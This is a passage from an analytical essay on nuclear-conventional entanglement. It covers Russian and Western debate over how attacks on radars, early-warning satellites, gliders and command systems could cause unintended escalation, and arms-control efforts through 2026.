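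The conditions allow the president to use nuclear weapons but do not require it. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), describes the revision as lowering the declared threshold to intimidate NATO, not as a sign that nuclear use in Ukraine had become more likely. Ukraine has since sent large waves of drones across the border, and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. In November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Moscow had not needed to use nuclear weapons in that war and so had never decided to. But he also wrote that a massed conventional attack could justify a nuclear strike if it threatened Russia's existence or threatened to cause unacceptable damage, according to Kommersant's *Медведев назвал условие использования ядерного оружия Россией* (2026).

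A published doctrine can also restrain the government that wrote it. Podvig (2026), in *The limits of nuclear threats*, writes that foreign governments condemned Russia's nuclear threats in 2022. Russian officials afterwards denied any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and began citing their written conditions for nuclear use. Russia widened those conditions in 2024, so they now restrain it less.

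### Boost-glide weapons

A ballistic missile climbs far above the atmosphere, where radars can detect it from thousands of kilometres away. A boost-glide weapon flies much lower, so the curve of the Earth hides it until it is close. Russia's early-warning radars might detect it three or four minutes before impact, compared with ten to fifteen minutes for a ballistic missile.

Simple geometry gives similar numbers. An object at height h comes into view of a ground radar at a distance, measured along the ground, of

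d = R × arccos(R / (R + h))

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometres, and the angle is in radians. A glider at 40 kilometres appears about 710 kilometres away, which it covers in four minutes at 3 kilometres a second. A ballistic warhead at 1,200 kilometres appears about 3,600 kilometres away. If it moves over the ground at 5.5 kilometres a second, the radar has about eleven minutes. The heights and speeds here are illustrative, and a radar on Russia's border would give a target deep inside the country more time.

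Suppose the United States fires gliders at a few Russian airfields during a conventional war. Russian satellites detect the launches, but nobody in Moscow can tell where the gliders are going because they manoeuvre. By the time radars pick them up, it is too late to launch the missiles in the silos. Russia must either base its launch decision on the satellite warning alone or give up launch under attack against this kind of weapon.

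Relying on satellites alone would be dangerous even if the United States had fired nothing, because satellites can give false alarms that radars now help to catch. In September 1983 Soviet satellites wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because ground radars showed nothing. A blank radar screen would not, however, rule out an attack by gliders. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov consider a war started by a false satellite alarm "probably the biggest risk" that these weapons create. They add that Moscow suspects American gliders will carry nuclear warheads, because that would make the gliders more effective against Russia's strategic forces.

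The United States has not fielded the intercontinental gliders that Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov had in mind. Its first operational hypersonic system is the Army's Dark Eagle, a conventional, truck-launched weapon with a range of more than 1,700 miles, according to Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General*. Lieutenant General Frank Lozano said in an interview that the Army has finished deploying the first battery, as Kommersant's *Армия США развернула первую батарею гиперзвуковых комплексов LRHW* (2026) reported on 26 November.

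Dark Eagle cannot reach Russia's silo fields from American soil. A battery has only eight missiles, and Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov thought it would take hundreds to threaten the whole arsenal. But from Germany it could reach Moscow in much less than the forty to sixty minutes they assumed for a flight from the United States. Some Russian experts already feared in 2017 that a few gliders could destroy the command centres around the capital. Arbatov and his colleagues dismissed this fear because Russia has many such centres and built some to survive even a direct nuclear hit. A shorter flight from Europe does not change that, but it gives Russia less time to find out what is happening.

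Russia was the first country to field an intercontinental glider, the Avangard. It has been in service since 2019, and Russia now has 12, each with a single nuclear warhead, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). In 2017 Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov could not tell whether Russia's gliders would be nuclear or conventional. They expected nuclear gliders to be used mainly to get a limited strike, perhaps even a single weapon, through American missile defences. Twelve gliders would suit that purpose but could not disarm the United States.

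### Satellites

Most wars between great powers would now extend to space, because modern armed forces can barely fight without satellites. In 2017, by Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov's count, about a quarter of military satellites were in low orbit, including many that photograph the ground or intercept signals from it. Another fifth were in medium orbits, where navigation satellites fly. The remaining 55 percent were in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator, or in highly elliptical orbits, which reach far from the Earth. The early-warning and strategic communication satellites, which matter most for nuclear war, are in these high orbits.

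Russian strategists see satellites as the weak point of NATO's precision weapons. Specialists at Vympel, a design bureau involved in anti-satellite weapons, recommended attacks in space as a deterrent that could hurt an enemy decisively "without harming the population". Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov expect both sides to jam or attack reconnaissance, navigation and communications satellites early, even in a local war.

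Some of the communications satellites also carry orders to nuclear submarines and bombers. In a crisis both countries would send as many submarines and bombers as possible to sea or into the air, where they depend most on the satellites. If the United States lost contact with part of its nuclear force, it might suspect that Russia was preparing a nuclear attack and raise its readiness, which would alarm Moscow.

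Attacks on early-warning satellites would be worse. If Russia lost several, it might take this for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces and begin the procedure for launching its missiles. Under standard procedures, it would probably not launch them until its radars had confirmed an attack or been destroyed. That safeguard would be gone if the United States had already bombed radars on the border to help its aircraft get through. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov say Moscow believes Washington understands this and would react the same way to losing its own satellites.

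For that reason the authors expect both sides to spare early-warning satellites in a conventional war. They see two ways this restraint could fail. The first is a limited strategic strike. To get a few missiles through American defences, Russia might first have to blind the satellites and radars that guide those defences. But it would also need the United States to see that only a few missiles were coming. Russia could hardly do both, which is a further reason to doubt that such a strike would stay limited. The authors think Russia could also attack the radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain with conventional weapons. This would raise the same problem, because those radars serve both missile defence and nuclear warning.

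The second way is an accidental attack on early-warning satellites. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov claim "a very high probability" that attacks on communications satellites would also destroy a few early-warning satellites, because the two share high orbits. They do not explain how this would happen. Geostationary orbit is about 265,000 kilometres around, so a weapon aimed at one satellite is unlikely to hit another by chance. It is more plausible that an attacker would mistake an early-warning satellite for a communications satellite, or damage a satellite that does both jobs. Russia's new Tundra satellites belong to what the chapter describes as a unified system for "military command and threat detection", which suggests that an enemy could not attack one function without affecting the other. The risk is real, but the chapter gives no evidence that it is very high.

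Washington could also misread an attack. Zhao and Li report that some Chinese experts favour destroying American early-warning satellites in a regional war so that China's conventional missiles could get past local defences. These experts expect Washington to understand this limited purpose, but Zhao and Li argue that it might instead think China was preparing a nuclear strike to frighten the United States into stopping fighting.

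Russia depends on early-warning satellites more than the United States does because it relies more on launch under attack. It depends less on communications satellites because it expects to fight mostly on land near its own borders. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov counted two working Tundra early-warning satellites in 2017, and in March 2025 the specialist website *Russian strategic nuclear forces* reported that only three still seemed to be working. With so few satellites, Russia could mistake an ordinary breakdown during a war for an attack.

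### Cyber attack

Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov judge that nuclear command systems are probably safe from hackers, except for the radio channels that control satellites. An intruder who disabled the channels of early-warning satellites, or used them to create a false warning, could start a nuclear war. The three writers expect great powers to avoid anything so dangerous, and they worry more about terrorists, or a rogue state in a crisis. They propose that the great powers agree on procedures for detecting cyber attacks, sharing information and jointly tracing the source.

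Their confidence about the rest is hard to reconcile with the secrecy that kept them from discussing the subject in detail. Isolating a network also doesn't fully protect it. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges whose control network had no connection to the internet.

Zhao and Li found much more concern in China, where analysts fear intrusions into nuclear command systems. Zhao and Li argue that just discovering an intruder could cause escalation, because the victim cannot tell spying from preparation for sabotage. Acton found the difference between the two teams hard to explain. He saw little Russian writing on the question and noted that outsiders did not know whether Russia's government and military were as unconcerned as its analysts. He suggested that talks with Moscow might have to begin by asking whether it saw a problem.

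Russia's 2020 and 2024 nuclear doctrines both allow nuclear use in response to an attack that would disrupt its nuclear retaliation, whatever the means. Neither names cyber attack as a reason for nuclear use, but a successful one on Russia's nuclear command system would meet that condition. Russia has therefore left itself room to treat such an attack as grounds for nuclear use, though this does not show that one is feasible.

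### The treaty proposals and their fate

Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov wanted Washington and Moscow to notify each other of cruise-missile deployments and to limit gliders and anti-satellite weapons by treaty. Acton thought the prospects were bleak but urged both governments to study the proposals on deployments, intercontinental gliders and anti-satellite weapons.

For shorter-range gliders, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov proposed extending the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty covered only ballistic and cruise missiles, and a glider is neither. The extension would have banned weapons like the US Army's Dark Eagle. Instead, the treaty collapsed when the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied this and promised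 not to deploy land-based missiles of these ranges unless the United States did, but dropped the promise in August 2025.

Intercontinental gliders, whatever warhead they carried, were to count under a successor to New START, the 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces. This would have capped the weapons that Russia feared most. Russia's own Avangard glider fell under New START because it sits on a type of missile that the treaty counted. But Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) had estimated that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent once the treaty's limits ended, though refitting all its land-based missiles would take years.

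Some restraint seemed possible at first. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. By August, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington had turned down Moscow's offer to keep the old limits, saying it wanted a better agreement that included China, and no dialogue was under way. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

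In 2017, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov saw a chance to limit anti-satellite weapons. Neither the United States nor Russia had deployed a weapon built to attack satellites, and the missile interceptors that could hit satellites did not appear able to reach high orbits. A ban on testing dedicated anti-satellite weapons would therefore protect the satellites in those orbits, which are the most important for nuclear command. Washington had long objected that nobody could verify such a ban, so Acton suggested narrower measures to protect only the high orbits.

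In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in low orbit with a ground-launched missile. The United States responded in April 2022 by pledging not to conduct destructive tests of such missiles, and in December 2022 the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea over Russia's opposition. The pledge covers only tests, so the United States may still build the weapons. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit, after American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon.

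By then Washington had broken off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow, the regular channel for discussing such matters. It did so after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, following three meetings under President Biden, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a new dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and named no steps towards limiting weapons. Putin said their declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

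## How Western analysts used and disputed the chapter

James Acton, who edited the volume, was the first Western analyst to build on the Russian chapter. In the book's closing policy chapter, he wrote that perhaps the most important finding was that strategists in Russia and China pay very little attention to the possibility of unintended escalation. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov were unusual in worrying about it, and in seeing that Russian attacks on the United States could cause it, although most of their analysis concerns American weapons.

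Acton thought the Russian and Chinese confidence that nobody escalates by accident was itself dangerous, because leaders who share it take fewer precautions in peacetime and are quicker to assume the worst about an ambiguous event in a war.

Acton wanted Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov's treaty proposals studied, but he put more hope in steps each government could take alone and in secret, such as making its planners weigh the risk of escalation when they buy a weapon or draw up a war plan. These steps need no agreement with an adversary, though outsiders cannot tell whether any government has taken them.

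### From Russian fears to American ones

The Russian chapter mostly concerns how Moscow might misread an American attack, whereas Acton's *Escalation Through Entanglement* (International Security, 2018) concentrates on how Washington might misread a Russian or Chinese one. His main example is the American early-warning system. He argues that Russia or China would have strong reasons to attack parts of it in a conventional war, and that even a limited attack could reduce Washington's ability to see a nuclear strike coming.

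Such an attack could cause escalation through crisis instability, the familiar Cold War problem in which a government fears losing its nuclear weapons and considers using them first. Acton added two mechanisms, which he called misinterpreted warning and the damage-limitation window.

Misinterpreted warning occurs when one country attacks a dual-use system for conventional reasons and its opponent takes the attack as preparation for nuclear war. In Acton's example from Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Russia attacks American early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles can get through the defences in Europe. "But from our perspective," Acton said, "it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war."

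The damage-limitation window arises from American war plans. The United States openly plans to reduce the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war, mainly by destroying enemy nuclear weapons before the enemy can fire them. It needs working satellites and communications to do this. If Washington expected to lose them, it might act early for fear that it could no longer limit the damage by the time the war turned nuclear.

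Some readers took this to mean that the United States could disarm Russia or China. Acton later added a preface saying that it could not, and that damage-limitation operations would almost certainly fail. He argued that leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they might not understand how poorly it would work. The mechanism could therefore operate even if Russia's arsenal were secure, as long as an American president overestimated what the armed forces could do. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov had made a similar point about Russia, whose leaders fear a disarming strike that the three consider impractical.

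Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov expected both sides generally to spare early-warning satellites in a conventional war. Acton disagreed because he thought Russia would have an ordinary military reason to attack them. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), he later found a similar reason for the United States to attack Russia's. Early-warning satellites would probably be Russia's best means of detecting American boost-glide weapons, so if those weapons carried conventional warheads, Washington would have a motive to destroy the satellites in a conventional war.

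Acton called attacks of this kind "incidental" because they damage nuclear command as a side effect. He pointed out that NATO's own deployments could make them more likely. NATO keeps few forces in the Baltic states and relies on rapid reinforcement, so in a war the United States would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at command systems, to gain time. A larger permanent force would provoke Moscow in peacetime but reduce the need for such strikes.

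Bahney and Péczeli also drew on the volume in *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, a 2021 paper for a study supporting US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. They adopted the volume's three-part definition of entanglement and repeated several of its proposals. They also stated as fact that the Soviet Union had put nuclear and conventional forces on the same bases for economic and administrative reasons. The Russian chapter says this without citing a source, and Bahney and Péczeli added no evidence for it.

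Bahney and Péczeli disputed the chapter's expectation that an attack on a mainly conventional base would lead to rapid nuclear escalation. They thought Russia would probably understand that such an attack did not necessarily signal an overwhelming strategic attack. They saw the main danger in dual-use command and warning systems, and identified a motive for attacking Russian radars that the chapter does not mention. The radars that warn of missile attack also track satellites, so the United States might bomb them early in a war to protect its own satellites from Russian weapons.

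Their first recommendation was for each country to set up a team of strategists, planners and intelligence officials within its military command. The team would put Acton's idea of awareness into practice by reviewing war plans and new weapons for escalation risks, with a right to object, and by advising leaders in a crisis.

### The case against entanglement

In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, an Atlantic Council brief, Kroenig and Massa (2021) rejected the theory almost entirely. They complained that its supporters write of "pressures" and "spirals" without explaining why a leader would decide to launch a nuclear weapon. In their view, the theory rests on the "use it or lose it" idea that a government that expects to lose its nuclear weapons will fire them first.

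Kroenig and Massa call this a false dilemma. A government in that position can negotiate, surrender or fight on with conventional weapons. It can also send its submarines to sea, disperse its mobile missiles or put its forces on alert. They argue that against an opponent able to retaliate, a nuclear strike is almost always worse than these options, because it invites the attack the government fears. They ask why the threat of retaliation should fail here if it deters nuclear attack in general.

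Kroenig and Massa then consider the reverse case. Russia regularly flies nuclear-capable bombers near the borders of the United States and its allies, and they argue that few, if any, serious Western analysts would answer such a flight with a nuclear strike. They see no reason to expect worse judgement from Moscow or Beijing.

They also doubt that a country could fire first even if it wanted to. A bomber detected 100 kilometres away and flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour would arrive in six minutes. In that time the defender would have to identify it, inform the leadership, decide, send orders and launch. Many American aircraft are stealthy, so there might be no warning.

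Their historical cases point the same way:

- During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American bombers of types that could carry nuclear weapons, while American leaders were making nuclear threats. Moscow did not escalate.
- In 1991 the United States used B-52 bombers and Tomahawk missiles, both of which had nuclear roles, to attack Iraq and wreck its command system. Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons.
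- India flew nuclear-capable Mirage aircraft against Pakistani forces in 1999 and again in later clashes, and neither country took this for the start of a nuclear attack.

These cases show that governments do not automatically treat a dual-capable weapon as a nuclear one. They are weaker evidence about attacks on nuclear forces. During the Korean War, the Soviet Union had only a few nuclear weapons and little means of hitting the United States with them, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that nuclear powers have never fought a large-scale war with each other, and they know of no case in which dual-use weapons could plausibly have disarmed a nuclear state.

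A later conflict came somewhat closer to the chapter's scenario. In May 2025 India fired missiles at several Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The two countries agreed a ceasefire the same day. This supports the chapter's critics, although neither country has an early-warning system like Russia's or a comparable plan to launch missiles before an attack lands.

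### How far the criticism reaches

Kroenig and Massa list the Russian chapter among the important works on the subject, but otherwise cite it only for the argument that a country may mistake a dual-capable weapon on a conventional mission for a nuclear attack. The chapter makes this argument about Iskander missiles in Kaliningrad and about gliders. However, most of it concerns conventional attacks on nuclear bases, radars and satellites, which Kroenig and Massa treat as a separate problem, for which they cite other writers.

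Kroenig and Massa's reasoning still applies to part of that larger argument, most strongly to shared bases. After an attack on those bases, Russia would keep most of its arsenal and have time to use most of the alternatives they list. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov do not explain why Russia would ignore those alternatives.

The criticism is weaker when applied to limited strategic strikes. Kroenig and Massa argue that a country with vulnerable forces gains nothing by firing one or two nuclear weapons, since the United States could respond by destroying the rest. But they exempt Russia, because a country with a survivable arsenal "can make credible threats of limited nuclear war". They also say Russia plans to use nuclear weapons deliberately as part of a conventional war. On this point they disagree with the chapter mainly about whether to call the result inadvertent.

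Kroenig and Massa do not discuss Russia's reliance on launch under attack, which is central to the chapter. A president who believes that Russia is already under attack by hundreds of nuclear warheads must either fire the silo missiles or lose them, with no time for diplomacy. Russia could still wait and retaliate with its submarines and mobile missiles, so the dilemma remains partly false, but a leader would have to realize this in time.

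Their point about timing may even strengthen the chapter's warning about gliders. If radar detects a glider too late for Russia to respond, Moscow has more reason to act on satellite warning alone, which carries the risk of a false alarm that the chapter describes.

The theory also relies less on "use it or lose it" than Kroenig and Massa suggest. Acton had already published his two other mechanisms, and neither requires a government to fear losing its arsenal. Anyone defending those mechanisms still has to answer Kroenig and Massa's basic challenge and explain why a leader who had lost some satellites would use nuclear weapons rather than wait. Misinterpreted warning explains why the leader might be afraid, but it only partly explains why that fear would lead to a launch.

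Kroenig and Massa also argue that entanglement can make war less likely, because a country may avoid attacking dual-use systems for fear of the consequences. The Russian authors partly agree, since they expect both sides to spare early-warning satellites for this reason. But the benefit depends on leaders taking the danger seriously. Kroenig and Massa advise the United States to keep dual-use systems on its target lists and to tell its adversaries so, which would remove the caution they describe.

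Western analysts who dispute the chapter object mainly that changing policy would demand too much. The changes they consider are giving up dual-capable bombers, leaving enemy command systems untouched or building separate systems for nuclear and conventional forces. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov instead propose notifications and limits on gliders and anti-satellite weapons. These would demand far less, so even a reader who thinks the risk is small could support them.

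Bahney and Péczeli, writing soon afterwards, cited and accepted the brief's finding that great powers had used dual-capable weapons for decades without nuclear escalation. They still concluded that threats to command and warning systems could cause escalation, because these systems had lost much of their Cold War redundancy and now faced new cyber and anti-satellite weapons.

The Russian chapter does not discuss artificial intelligence, but some later work has connected entanglement with AI. In the note that cites the chapter, Kroenig and Massa also cite a 2021 article by James Johnson on AI and "catalytic" nuclear war, a war between nuclear states that a third party sets off. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov described a version without AI, in which terrorists create a false warning through a satellite's radio channels. Topychkanov later moved to the Stockholm International Peace Research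 Institute, where he edited a 2020 collection on AI and nuclear risk in South Asia.

### Escalation as a Russian plan

Specialists on Russian strategy raised a different objection, that much of the escalation feared in the chapter would be planned. A few months before the chapter appeared, Fink (2017) had described in *The Evolving Russian Concept of Strategic Deterrence* how Russian analysts hoped to control escalation with a range of military tools, and had warned that their approach could itself cause escalation. Kofman and Fink (2022) gave the fullest account in *Escalation Management and Nuclear Employment in Russian Military Strategy*, which updates an article from June 2020 and draws on a CNA study of more than 700 articles from Russian military publications.

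In the strategy they describe, Russia first tries to frighten its opponent with displays of force. If that fails, Russia fires conventional missiles at a few important economic or military targets and threatens to use nuclear weapons. It may then use a nuclear weapon as a demonstration, against a target in a third country or against enemy troops. At each stage Russia tries to do enough damage to convince the opponent that it will lose more than it can gain by fighting on, while leaving it a way out. Russian writers call this "dosing" the damage.

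Kofman and Fink agree with the chapter on several points. They find that the Russian military fears a massed air and missile attack it cannot stop, and expects a war between great powers to turn nuclear eventually. They also find that the Russian military, unlike the Soviet military, believes limited nuclear use need not lead to uncontrolled escalation. In 2017 Acton thought Western analysts were missing the Russian discussion of limited strategic strikes. By 2020 Kofman and Fink were describing such strikes, but they placed them late in a very large war, much later than the chapter does.

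They also correct the chapter's emphasis, arguing that Russia's main fear has shifted from a conventional strike that destroys its nuclear arsenal to a long air campaign that paralyses its armed forces and wrecks its economy. Conventional missiles have also taken over some of the early tasks that Russia once gave to shorter-range nuclear weapons. Russia depended most on early nuclear use around 2000, when its conventional forces were weakest, and has depended on it less since. Sparing nuclear bases would do little to calm a government that mainly fears losing its power stations and factories.

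Kofman and Fink's evidence also qualifies the claim that Russian strategists ignore unintended escalation. Russian military writers try to choose targets that will not provoke it, and they have debated for years whether a limited nuclear strike could be controlled. But they mostly discuss how an opponent might react to a deliberate Russian strike, so the chapter's criticism that they neglect how Russia might misread an American strike still holds.

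Both accounts can be true of the same war. Under the strategy Kofman and Fink describe, Russia may strike first when it believes an attack is imminent. If that belief is wrong, because Moscow has misunderstood a movement of ships or the loss of a radar, Russia would be carrying out a deliberate plan in response to a mistake. The United States would therefore need both to avoid causing the mistake and to convince Moscow that a limited nuclear strike would not make Washington back down.

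### What the war in Ukraine has tested

Ukraine has attacked two of the types of target that the chapter identifies as most dangerous to attack. On the night of 22–23 May 2024, its drones struck the early-warning radar station at Armavir in southern Russia, and satellite photographs showed damage to a radar building. A few days later, a drone attacked a second station near Orsk, more than 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, with unclear results. Ukraine wanted to limit Russia's ability to track Ukrainian operations in the south. American officials told Kyiv they were concerned that Moscow might think its nuclear deterrent was under attack.

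Moscow did not invoke the condition on attacks against sites needed for nuclear retaliation in its 2020 nuclear doctrine. Rogozin, then a senator and former deputy prime minister, warned that such attacks could destroy strategic stability, but Russia took no visible nuclear step in response.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from lorries parked near air bases deep inside Russia. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed roughly half of those. The aircraft hit included Tu-95 bombers, which are part of Russia's strategic nuclear forces and had been firing conventional missiles at Ukraine. Moscow called the operation terrorism, and President Putin told President Trump that Russia would have to respond, which it did with a large conventional missile and drone attack on Ukrainian cities.

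Analysts generally concluded that the raid had done more harm to Russia's ability to bomb Ukraine than to its nuclear deterrent. Bombers are the least important part of that deterrent. The radar at Armavir faces south-west, while most American land-based missiles would arrive over the Arctic.

Russia's restraint is evidence against any claim that damage to nuclear forces leads almost automatically to nuclear use. Moscow had a written justification, a strong motive to deter further attacks and an opponent that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. If losing a few bombers created strong pressure to use the remaining weapons, there should have been some sign of it. Kroenig and Massa's argument that governments have other options fits what happened quite well.

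But the chapter's forecast is about a war between Russia and NATO, and the war in Ukraine differs from that case in the most important ways. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow could not mistake the loss of a radar for the start of a Ukrainian nuclear attack. The strikes were small and more than a year apart, which gave Russia time to work out what had happened. Russia was not losing the war, and the United States had worked to stay out of it. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) describes President Biden as determined to avoid fighting between NATO and Russian forces, which he feared could escalate.

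If American missiles had hit Armavir during a war with NATO, Russian commanders would have had to ask whether American submarines in the Mediterranean were about to fire through the gap in radar coverage. Ukraine's attacks could not raise that question because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. The attacks are good evidence of how Russia reacts to losing nuclear equipment, but they show very little about how it would interpret the same loss if the attacker could follow it with a nuclear strike.
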